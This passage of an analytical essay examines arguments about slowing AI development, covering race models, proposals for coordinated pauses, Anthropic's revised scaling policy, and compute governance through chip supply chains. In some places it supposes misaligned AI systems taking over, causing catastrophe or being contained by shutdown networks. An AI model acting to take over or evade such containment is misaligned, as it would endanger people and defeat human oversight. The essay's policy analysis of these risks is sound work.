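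The result depends on how likely the players think destruction is. Using Grace's payoffs, with *p* as the probability of destruction, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 45%. If the rival builds, building too is the better choice when *p* is below 90%. Grace cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. A player who believed that figure would build whatever the rival did, which would make her model an ordinary arms race.

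She warned, however, that she had invented the numbers and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of research. If extinction is counted as a loss of 100 units, the first threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, which is within the range the researchers gave. The second stays at 90%, because in this model a rival who builds has already exposed everyone to the full risk. Fear of extinction can therefore make people willing to refrain together but does little to make them refrain alone. This supports Grace against the claim that competitors must always race, but also supports the pessimists' doubts that an agreement would hold if its members could not check on one another.

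Grace also built a more detailed model in a spreadsheet. Each side divides its effort between capability and safety, and each side's safety work partly protects the other. In one example, she gave unaligned AGI only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. If half of one's safety work carries over to the rival, the best choice in the model is to put all effort into safety and give up any chance of winning, because a safer rival is worth more than an unsafe victory. Most people would instead expect racing to be right in this case. Grace admitted that the models probably weren't very good. The example depends heavily on the rival using the safety work, since otherwise one gives up the race for no benefit. Her more modest conclusion, that the right speed is not obvious,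 still holds.

A harder objection to answer came from a reader who wrote that nobody ever faces a single choice between building and not building. Developers decide whether to make a system slightly better than the last one, which usually turns out well and brings in money. At some point one of these systems would kill everyone, but nobody knows which one. If ninety-nine laboratories think the next step is too dangerous and one does not, that laboratory can still take it. Developers therefore differ from the players in Grace's games, who know which button may destroy them.

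Grace objected to the assumption that "we" means the United States. She argued that if the US is willing to restrain AI and holds back only because it fears China won't, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Many American writers had treated Chinese policy as something nobody could influence. Grace had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, perhaps a hundred of whom replied, and she found it much like dealing with Americans. Their replies are evidence against the idea that China can't be persuaded, though they don't show what its government would accept.

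### Laboratories, officials and the public

Alexander also objected that a worldwide agreement would be difficult, though he had partly withdrawn this objection, and that slowing AI risked alienating the laboratories, which employed safety teams, paid them well and gave them access to the latest models. Most future safety researchers would also come from the wider AI field, whose members might start to see the safety community the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, expected regulation to fail because everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to make enemies of AI researchers.

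Grace disliked it when people called a campaign to slow AI "defecting". Most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, she wrote, and many already consider the risk serious, so a push for caution cooperates with them. The others, she argued, have no moral right to endanger everyone. She granted that laboratories might punish those who pressed for delay. That is a practical problem, and calling the campaign a betrayal makes it look like a moral one. Her reply deals with the accusation better than with the practical problem, because a laboratory can exclude critics whether or not they have wronged it.

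She was unusually optimistic about persuasion. She could not remember any trouble discussing the risk with strangers, and mentioned a worried make-up artist, a driver in Santiago and her own therapist. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders might be enough for a decent slowdown, though she had little evidence for this. Another reader reported that friends and family thought the idea was crazy.

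A more substantial reply agreed that the public was uneasy but doubted that this would move governments. The commenter wrote that the public seemed less concerned about AI than about climate change and nuclear war, and countries still burn fossil fuels and keep nuclear arsenals. President Obama had asked his scientific advisers about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book, and concluded that the threat was not immediate enough to need attention. Someone answered that genetically modified crops had met weaker opposition than fossil fuels and had still suffered long delays, because they were new and governments could restrict them without much immediate sacrifice. If that is the explanation, restricting AI requires a greater sacrifice each year as businesses come to depend on it, so the time spent dismissing restraint made it harder to achieve.

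Some people feared that ignorant officials would write the wrong rules. Grace thought that hardly mattered if the aim was only to slow things down, because clumsy regulation often does that. Her argument is stronger for broad obstruction than for narrow rules. One commenter guessed, for example, with little confidence, that a ban on training runs costing over $10 million might slightly hasten AGI by pushing researchers towards better algorithms.

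### What a delay would be worth

Grace suspected AI risk thinkers of treating any force that isn't zero as unlimited, so that a delay that cannot last forever counts as no delay, and a rule that misses one project counts as worthless. She allowed that huge efforts might buy only a couple of years, but said safety research would continue during that time. Geopolitics changes often, and public opinion can turn quickly, as it did in February 2020, so one year might win several more. Eight billion people would each have another year, and only a tiny part of that time would need to be used well for the delay to matter. Regulation and public distaste have also often held things up for much longer than two years.

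Alexander later objected that a delay should be measured by how much time it adds between the world recognizing the danger and the danger arriving, not by calendar time. On this view, a delay that postpones both equally gains nothing. This seems too strong, because researchers and politicians don't wait for the most advanced system before they act. But for the reason he gives, a quiet early delay could be worth less than a shorter one that comes after people are alarmed.

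Shah's main objection was that a pause could make the eventual danger greater. While developers hold back, chips keep getting cheaper and algorithms keep improving, which creates an "overhang" of unused capability. When the pause ends, someone can use all of it at once, so the next system may be a much bigger advance than it would have been without the pause, arrive with less warning, and have a better chance of taking over. Grace discussed related arguments, such as the argument that safety work is most useful just before the dangerous system arrives, so it is better to save any delay for then. She thought these arguments could support either side.

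The size of an overhang depends on what drives hardware progress. In 2022 Brundage attributed the falling cost of computing mainly to general advances in semiconductors and to demand from video games, which a pause in AI would not have stopped. A later commenter called the overhang argument close to indefensible, arguing that AI had since greatly accelerated chip manufacturing, so slowing AI would slow that too. Algorithms could still improve during a pause in training. The overhang objection also applies much more to temporary pauses than to a lasting limit, or to one that also covers chip production.

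### Why so few people had discussed it

Several people have since looked for earlier advocates of a pause and found few. One commenter, writing after January 2025, traced the idea back only to the anonymous participant who questioned Yudkowsky in the 2021 discussion, and noted that this person was only asking questions. After that came lc's post and Grace's essay. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, another early post, complained that MIRI could have kept working on alignment while telling everybody else to try something different.

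lc had called the subject "quasi-taboo". Some readers recognised the feeling, but others said they had been discussing such plans for years, and Grace stressed that she knew only her own corner of the field. One commenter explained why he had long argued against calling for bans. With climate change, he wrote, governments can listen to climatologists, but the only acknowledged experts on AGI were in the industry, as if petroleum engineers were the only authorities on the climate. It seemed wiser to win them over first. He changed his mind partly because he came to expect AGI around 2030 instead of 2040, which left less time for winning anyone over.

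People who feared AI had helped to found the companies building it, which Alexander jokingly compared to a "broader fossil fuel community" where oil executives and environmental activists went to the same parties. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a response to him, traces this closeness to a shared belief that humanity should aim for a technological utopia. Grace suspected that similar feelings kept some people from considering a slowdown, because siding with the Luddites is painful for people who love technology, and a delay might mean dying just before AI cures ageing.

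Readers often took *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as an argument against slowing AI. In March 2023 Alexander asked them to stop citing him as an authority for that view. He wrote that he had only been describing the state of the debate and was not against slowing AI. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo defended the movement's earlier focus on technical alignment as one of its strengths. He thought the despair about technical alignment was unreasonable, because people have often badly underestimated how quickly science would grow and what it could solve.

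Grace's essay seems to have made people more willing to try to slow AI. A reviewer who had read it in draft judged it very influential, ranked it among the most important posts of 2022, and recalled that he and many others began to make slowing AI a goal around the time it appeared. But he had been hesitant about the draft, and thought later events had partly justified his hesitation. Much of the campaigning that followed seemed rhetorical to him. It won support through complaints about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, which would count against many technologies that don't threaten anyone's survival. He believed that technological progress has been the main source of humanity's success, and worried that people who allied themselves with opponents of technological progress in general would gradually come to share their beliefs.

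## A middle view: agreement among a few laboratories or states would be enough

Yudkowsky doubted that everyone able to build AGI would refrain, and Grace thought that shared beliefs might restrain many builders without any agreement. Other writers have proposed an agreement among only the few leading laboratories or states, which could slow down together, use their lead for safety work, and then stop the builders behind them from causing a catastrophe.

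Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described such a plan in 2022. He compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers. Developers who hurry may cause a catastrophe, but if they move too slowly, someone less careful gets ahead. Karnofsky hoped that the cautious developers would together always have enough power to "contain" the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from doing catastrophic damage.

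He did not want the cautious builders to stop work entirely, because he expected that the incautious would then end up with the more powerful systems. The restraint he had in mind falls mostly on other people, and he imagined it developing in stages:

1. Researchers devise reasonable tests of whether an AI system might be dangerous.
2. The leading companies promise not to build or deploy a system that the tests show to be dangerous.
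3. Newer companies make similar promises, since refusing would put off employees and investors.
4. Governments write the same principles into regulations and enforceable treaties.
5. Governments look for dangerous projects, at home and abroad, and stop them.

For the last stage, Karnofsky pointed to how the United States monitors other countries for signs of nuclear weapons programmes, without their permission, and may respond with anything from sanctions to military attack. Yudkowsky wanted an aligned AGI to do this job. Karnofsky would give much of it to states, which have some experience of it, though he expected AI systems to help with the monitoring. He was not very confident. Even if making a system safe took only 10% more effort, he wrote, the situation would be nerve-racking because so many builders might skip it.

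Critch's pivotal process also divides the work among several parties. In his example, several states and companies would make the internet far more secure and build a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters that can physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Each would build and install parts of the network, whereas in a pivotal act one laboratory would impose all of it on the world. Critch thought the shared version was safer because it changes the world piece by piece. A laboratory that plans to destroy other people's chips, by contrast, frightens its rivals into racing and has to hire people willing to break laws and violate borders.

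Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until Critch made it more specific. This is also a fair objection to Karnofsky's last stage, because dividing the work among many parties does not remove the need to coerce those who won't cooperate.

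Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, saw less need for coercion. He thought aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period without requiring a single decisive act, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the resources an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. He also warned that a laboratory strong enough to restrict everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. A coalition of laboratories would presumably alarm them just as much, so a small group hoping to restrain others probably needs the support of at least its own members' governments.

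### A race in which caution costs speed

If the leading developers race one another, they will soon lose the lead that would give them time for safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

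A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, μ, represents how much ability matters. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that skimping on safety gains them little.

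Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They began with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the AI research of the time, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

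For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, this means a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 0.01 higher chance of disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so the team has no reason to change its safety level. If both teams had started at 0.9, the same cut would have gained a team 0.009 and lost it 0.005, so both would have kept cutting.

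Both teams would prefer an agreement on complete safety. Each would win half the time with a safe system, for an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0.25 at the equilibrium. But if one team keeps the agreement, the other does best by cutting its safety to about 0.82. Cheating raises that team's expected value to 0.54, lowers the honest team's to 0.33, and exposes everybody to a 12% chance of disaster.

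When each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. When everyone knows every capability, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. The leader takes precautions up to the point where the runner-up would rather drop its own and overtake, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*. If the two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity, with a 70% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

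Averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a larger μ, which means that capability matters more. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win against many rivals. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

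These results favour an agreement among a few. Armstrong and colleagues recommended that groups build trust, adopt common aims and merge, and they suggested that teams which coordinate in this way might also agree to leave the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous. They also found that the race is safest when nobody knows how anyone is doing, but the members of an agreement need that information to check on one another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can interfere with trust. Sharing information helps members enforce a binding agreement, but laboratories that reveal their progress to one another without accepting any limit may only make the race more dangerous.

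The model leaves out much that matters for agreements, above all repeated dealings and enforceable promises. It covers a single race, after which nobody can punish a team that broke its word. Real laboratories release model after model and deal with the same rivals for years. In the two-team example, a team gains 0.04 once by cheating. If cheating also sent both teams back to the equilibrium in every later round, the cheat would lose 0.25 a round, and the promise would be easy to keep. But a team that believes the next system will decide everything has no reason to fear punishment in later rounds, so only an outside penalty, such as a fine or an inspector with the power to shut it down, could hold it to its promise.

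The model also assumes that every team judges the risk correctly and that none can choose not to build AI. The race ends with the first AI, so the model leaves out the later developers who worried Yudkowsky. It can therefore show why the leaders would gain from an agreement, but not whether they could contain everyone else.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the kind of promise in Karnofsky's second stage, but later withdrew it. In September 2023 it published the first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks that set levels of safeguards, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, these levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than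 its safety procedures.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge always had an exception. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

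Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do, but now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

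- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument themselves. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

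"Highly capable" is a high bar, roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with even one careless competitor. The July 2026 edition still has an Anthropic appendix on competitors. The condition about a lead resembles the formula Δ/*e*, in which the leader takes fewer precautions as its rivals catch up.

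Karnofsky led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, which he helped devise in 2023, and that he did not want responsible developers to slow down when others would not. He also described a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but can't persuade others that it is dangerous. Anthropic, for example, had strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out a serious risk. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that paused in the grey zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

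His own 2022 plan has this difficulty too. It starts with tests to identify which systems might be dangerous, and the promises, treaties and inspections all depend on the results. If the tests are inconclusive for years, governments may have no agreed reason to act until it is too late.

Karnofsky also denied that the race to powerful AI is a coordination problem. Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with him, reported that he rejects the common picture in which all developers want to slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, better guarantees would not be enough, because some developers would not want an agreement on any terms. His view is compatible with Anthropic's talk of a collective action problem, since Anthropic could be unwilling to stop alone because some of its rivals don't want to stop at all.

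Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the change but ended up moderately in favour of it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise it wouldn't honour. The old pledge had also given the company a reason not to declare that its models had reached a dangerous level. But a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved others to act. They feared that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would now weaken theirs. They added that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

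The episode is good evidence against relying on promises that one company makes alone, but weaker evidence against a joint agreement, because Anthropic was never part of one. Still, Yudkowsky had thought Anthropic was one of the laboratories most willing to coordinate, and even its leaders did not want to be bound while their competitors were not.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a way for developers to stop at the same time. When one developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work, the others learn of the result and pause related work, and all of them resume only under certain conditions. No developer would fall behind for being the first to find a danger. However, the scheme needs clear test results, so the grey zone would be a problem here too.

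### Why the laboratory heads don't simply agree

In April 2026, before that summer's pauses and appeals, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what exactly made coordination difficult. She wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity, and that all of them are racing. She asked whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four talked and decided on one together, and whether they couldn't win over the other people they needed and work out how to check on one another.

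Grace asked the same about the leader of China. Would he refuse to talk to the four? Is he beyond reason or incentives, or do they have nothing he wants? The four are rich, powerful and clever, and one has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Grace did not think they were trying as hard as they could.

Her post consists almost entirely of questions, and they are good ones because people often say "arms race" as if that explained everything. The heads of Anthropic and DeepMind had already partly answered her. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, both had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without input from regulators. Although this explains why none of the four stops alone, it doesn't explain why they don't stop together.

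One obstacle is antitrust law, which Karnofsky had mentioned in 2022. US law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good motives are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would endanger the public. Courts might treat a pact to stop training new models the same way. But competitors may lobby together for a law, so antitrust is a good reason to involve a government rather than do nothing. The four could lawfully ask Congress to impose the pause or to exempt them.

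Investors are a harder obstacle, because a chief executive who stopped work might lose the job to somebody who would restart it. One reader replied to Grace that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis hold power that others have lent them, and that it may depend on continued progress in AI. Musk owns more of his company but still needs capital from people who expect growth. Another reader wrote that chief executives control their companies less than they like others to imagine. A joint pause would ease this pressure, since no investor would lose ground to a rival, but all of them would lose the revenue they had expected from the next models.

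The four also have reasons to distrust one another. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI together and later fought in court, so in the racing model their enmity (*e*) is high. A reader of Karnofsky's plan suggested that leading groups hold shares in one another, as some car makers do. Each would then profit from a rival's success, which would lower *e*, though this arrangement would probably also draw antitrust scrutiny.

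Even a firm agreement among the four would leave other developers free to catch up, as Yudkowsky had warned. Some of these developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. To stop such developers, the four would need help from governments, as in Karnofsky's last stage.

The strongest objection is that neither the four heads nor the US government can give orders to Chinese developers. Grace is right that nobody has shown that China's leader would refuse a serious offer, but laboratory heads are badly placed to make one. They can't promise that other American companies will stop, and the US government decides which advanced chips can go to China. The two governments have since agreed to hold a dialogue about AI, which would at least involve people with the authority to bargain.

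David Krueger, an AI researcher, gave a different answer in testimony to Canada's Parliament, published on openparliament.ca. He said that developers generally believe an agreement is impossible, and that they are wrong. He also named motives that assurances about rivals would not remove, including the desire for money and, in some cases, a wish to see AI replace humanity. His remedy depends less on what developers want. He argued that the race could not continue at anything like its current pace if nobody in the world could get the enormous quantities of chips and energy that the largest data centres need.

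## Does AGI need so much computing power that few can build it?

Krueger's plan to cut off the largest data centres from chips and energy would work only if nobody can build AGI without such a data centre. The pessimists gave two reasons to doubt this. Some of their remarks imply that AGI depends mainly on an insight, and that anyone who had it could run an AGI on modest hardware. Others make the weaker claim that AGI will take enormous amounts of compute at first but less each year, until a small company or a group of hobbyists can afford it. States can hardly control AGI through chips if an insight is enough, but they can for a while if the compute requirement falls gradually, and the pessimists' case then depends on how long that is.

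### What Soares and Yudkowsky expected

Soares wrote in 2021 that he did not expect human-level intelligence to require human-level compute. He was commenting on forecasts in the style of Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the computation used by AI systems with that of a human brain. Soares thought these forecasts were conservative, and saw a decent chance that insight and innovation would play a big part, especially over fifty years.

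Yudkowsky took a similar view in a conversation with Richard Ngo late that year. One such forecast, as he described it, involved 10¹³ training steps of 10¹⁶ operations each, or 10²⁹ operations in total. He did not think biology could support that number. He pointed out that brains and computers both use electricity, but in such different amounts and through such different steps that nobody who knew the details would estimate one's use from the other's. He expected people to lose faith in brain-based estimates of computation too, once they learned anything specific about how the first AGI works.

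This confused Ngo, because details had moved him in the other direction. He had found it fairly convincing that AI would leap ahead as humans once did, until he looked more closely at how humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees. Soares, who was moderating, explained that Ngo wanted Yudkowsky to withdraw or clarify the claim that any specific observation about compute would change Ngo's mind in a predictable direction. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how to argue this in general terms. He had specific ideas about how to get AGI without simply scaling up, but he saw a dilemma in using them to make his case, because publishing a theory of AGI would do the world a disservice if it were true and prove nothing if it were false.

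That may be a good reason for silence, but it gives nobody else a reason to agree. Observations about compute had in fact influenced Yudkowsky's own opinion. In the chat with anonymous participants that September, he said he was very unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needs before it begins to generalise, and by how fast such systems improve with more compute. He considered this bad news because it suggested rapid progress, but it is partly good news for anyone who hopes to control AGI through chips, since it also suggests that much of the progress comes from compute.

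When Ngo asked how much existing hardware could do with better software, Yudkowsky guessed that a superintelligence could probably run a mind of human ability and speed on a 286, a processor from the early 1980s. He thought human researchers might eventually fit an AGI onto a home computer from 1995, but did not know whether getting close would take them a hundred years or a thousand. His most extreme claims are therefore about what is eventually possible, and are little help in predicting the next ten years.

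Ngo mentioned an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had reduced the computation needed for a fixed task 44-fold over seven years. Yudkowsky conceded that the great powers could keep an AGI locked up for seven years while software improved that much, if governments controlled all the chips for training neural networks and nobody could rent a public GPU farm. He added that the AGI would have to resemble a nuclear weapon, so that nobody felt tempted to turn it up further and everybody knew exactly which button caused the disaster. He also worried that there might be another change as large as the start of modern deep learning, which he dated to around 2006, and that the great powers would then have to lock down individual GPUs. Ngo did not expect another such change, partly because he thought neural networks had improved fairly continuously for decades.

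Yudkowsky also granted Carl Shulman's point about the narrow chip supply chain. He compared it to nuclear technology, where it helped greatly that few countries could mine uranium or build centrifuges. But he said that AI, unlike bombs, produces "streams of gold" for its owners.

### What the leading developers use

According to *Trends in AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000 times in total. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Larger runs may exist, because companies often don't disclose these figures. Grok 4 used one two-hundredth of the 10²⁹ operations in the forecast that Yudkowsky disputed. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would reach 10²⁹ in a little over three years.

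Runs like these need very large buildings. The largest AI data centre by electric power in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates its capacity at 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average, and projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. xAI's Colossus 2 draws slightly less power than New Carlisle but has more computing capacity, equal to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip used as a common unit. Since August 2024 the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

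Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the largest data centres cost tens of billions of dollars each. The project finds them with satellite images and public permits, so nobody is likely to build one in secret. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a $6.4 billion Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about one-eighteenth of Colossus 2.

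This evidence shows how the leading companies build AI today, but it does not establish the minimum compute that AGI requires, and data-centre figures cannot rule out an undiscovered method that needs far less. It does make such a method less likely in the near future. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so a company that could do without most of its chips would save a great deal of money. Thousands of capable people therefore have a strong reason to look for such a method, and their employers are still buying chips, which suggests that they have not found one.

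The same analysis implies that an agreement among four laboratory heads would not cover most of the necessary hardware. Most of the world's AI compute probably belongs to cloud companies and other firms outside the leading laboratories. These firms could rent it to a newcomer or try to build frontier models themselves.

### A narrow supply chain with leaks

The supply of these chips depends on few companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* identifies two other main bottlenecks, ASML's lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that an AI chip needs beside its processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory.

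Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. A government could therefore limit AI chips by restricting memory and packaging, without rationing the factories that also make processors for phones.

China is the obvious candidate to build a separate supply chain, and it has begun to. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so Epoch puts their combined computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's. It expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, and doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors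 from TSMC and memory from Korean companies. On these estimates, Shulman's argument has held up well, and export controls have probably helped keep the supply chain narrow.

But smugglers have evaded export controls on AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that they brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. The United States and some allies imposed these controls on other countries. Smuggling might be less common under controls that the governments of the main buyers also wanted to enforce, though nobody has tried any on this scale.

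Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, agrees that the supply chain makes control possible for now. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he argues that governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold, and that once chips have spread widely, it may be impossible to reverse the spread. The paper also shows how far MIRI has moved since 2021, when Yudkowsky regarded a shutdown of the computing industry as something from fiction. His institute now publishes plans for limiting training compute and a list of ways governments could lose the ability to do so.

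### How fast the requirement falls

Growing data centres are less reassuring because matching last year's capabilities keeps taking much less compute, as developers find better algorithms and training data. People usually express this decline as a factor per year. At 3× a year, a system that takes 3,000 chips now would take 1,000 next year.

Estimates of the factor vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2–6×, based on a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three figures between about 3× and 4×, which come from Epoch AI's work on training compute, a guess by Dario Amodei, and the falling price of open models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives much higher figures. The 60× in its title is the most dramatic reading, and the median of its fitted trends is 16×. Its author expected about 20× over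 the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2× and 200×.

Researchers usually estimate how fast compute requirements fall by picking a level of capability, finding the models that reached it with less and less compute, and drawing a line through them, often with only a few points. Using this method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a very wide range of rates, and warned that a careless reading of one comparison would imply an improvement of 5¹² times a year, or about 244 million. Benchmark scores can also mislead because developers can train a small model to do well on a test without making it equally good at real work. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader found it plausible that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 16–26× a year, but thought this overstated progress in algorithms.

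Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that gives its author's personal views, reviews published estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability falls. Including error bars, the estimates range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The author's best guess is 10×, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2× and 50×, though he says this guess could easily change. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a recent small model that took the same training compute but does much better on a test of general knowledge, and this comparison suggests 2–5× a year. No single figure is reliable enough to base a policy on, but together they indicate that the requirement is falling.

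#### Who benefits from the gains

It matters whether the efficiency gains are equally available to small builders. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew 10× a year, the later model should have been about a million times more efficient. That is hard to believe, according to the Epoch AI essay, because the two models' algorithms do not look so different. The essay offers two explanations, better data and methods that work best at large scale, and both matter for restraint.

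Better data can come from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation helps developers match existing models much more than it helps anyone build the first AGI.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides evidence for the other explanation. It compared modern transformers, the design behind most language models, with the older networks they replaced. Transformers were 6.3 times more efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times. On this account, most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from switching to transformers and from better balancing model size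 with the amount of data. Both changes became more valuable as companies spent more on compute.

If that is right, a hobbyist gains much less from published research than a large company does, and efficiency would improve more slowly if governments stopped compute from growing. But the result is shaky. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. The Epoch AI essay also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data seems to explain more easily.

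### Copying a finished model

All these estimates concern training, which anyone with a copy of a finished model can skip. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights (trained parameters) of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A thief who stole an AGI's weights would need hardly any of the infrastructure used to build it.

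Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal it. If the best open model trails the best closed one by about four months, and efficiency improves 10× a year, the compute needed to match a given model falls by only about half during that lag. At 3× a year, it falls by less than a third. A follower who catches up that quickly must therefore have a large cluster, have learned a lot from the leader's model, or both. Although a short lag is good evidence that capabilities spread fast, it does little to show that groups with few resources can create them.

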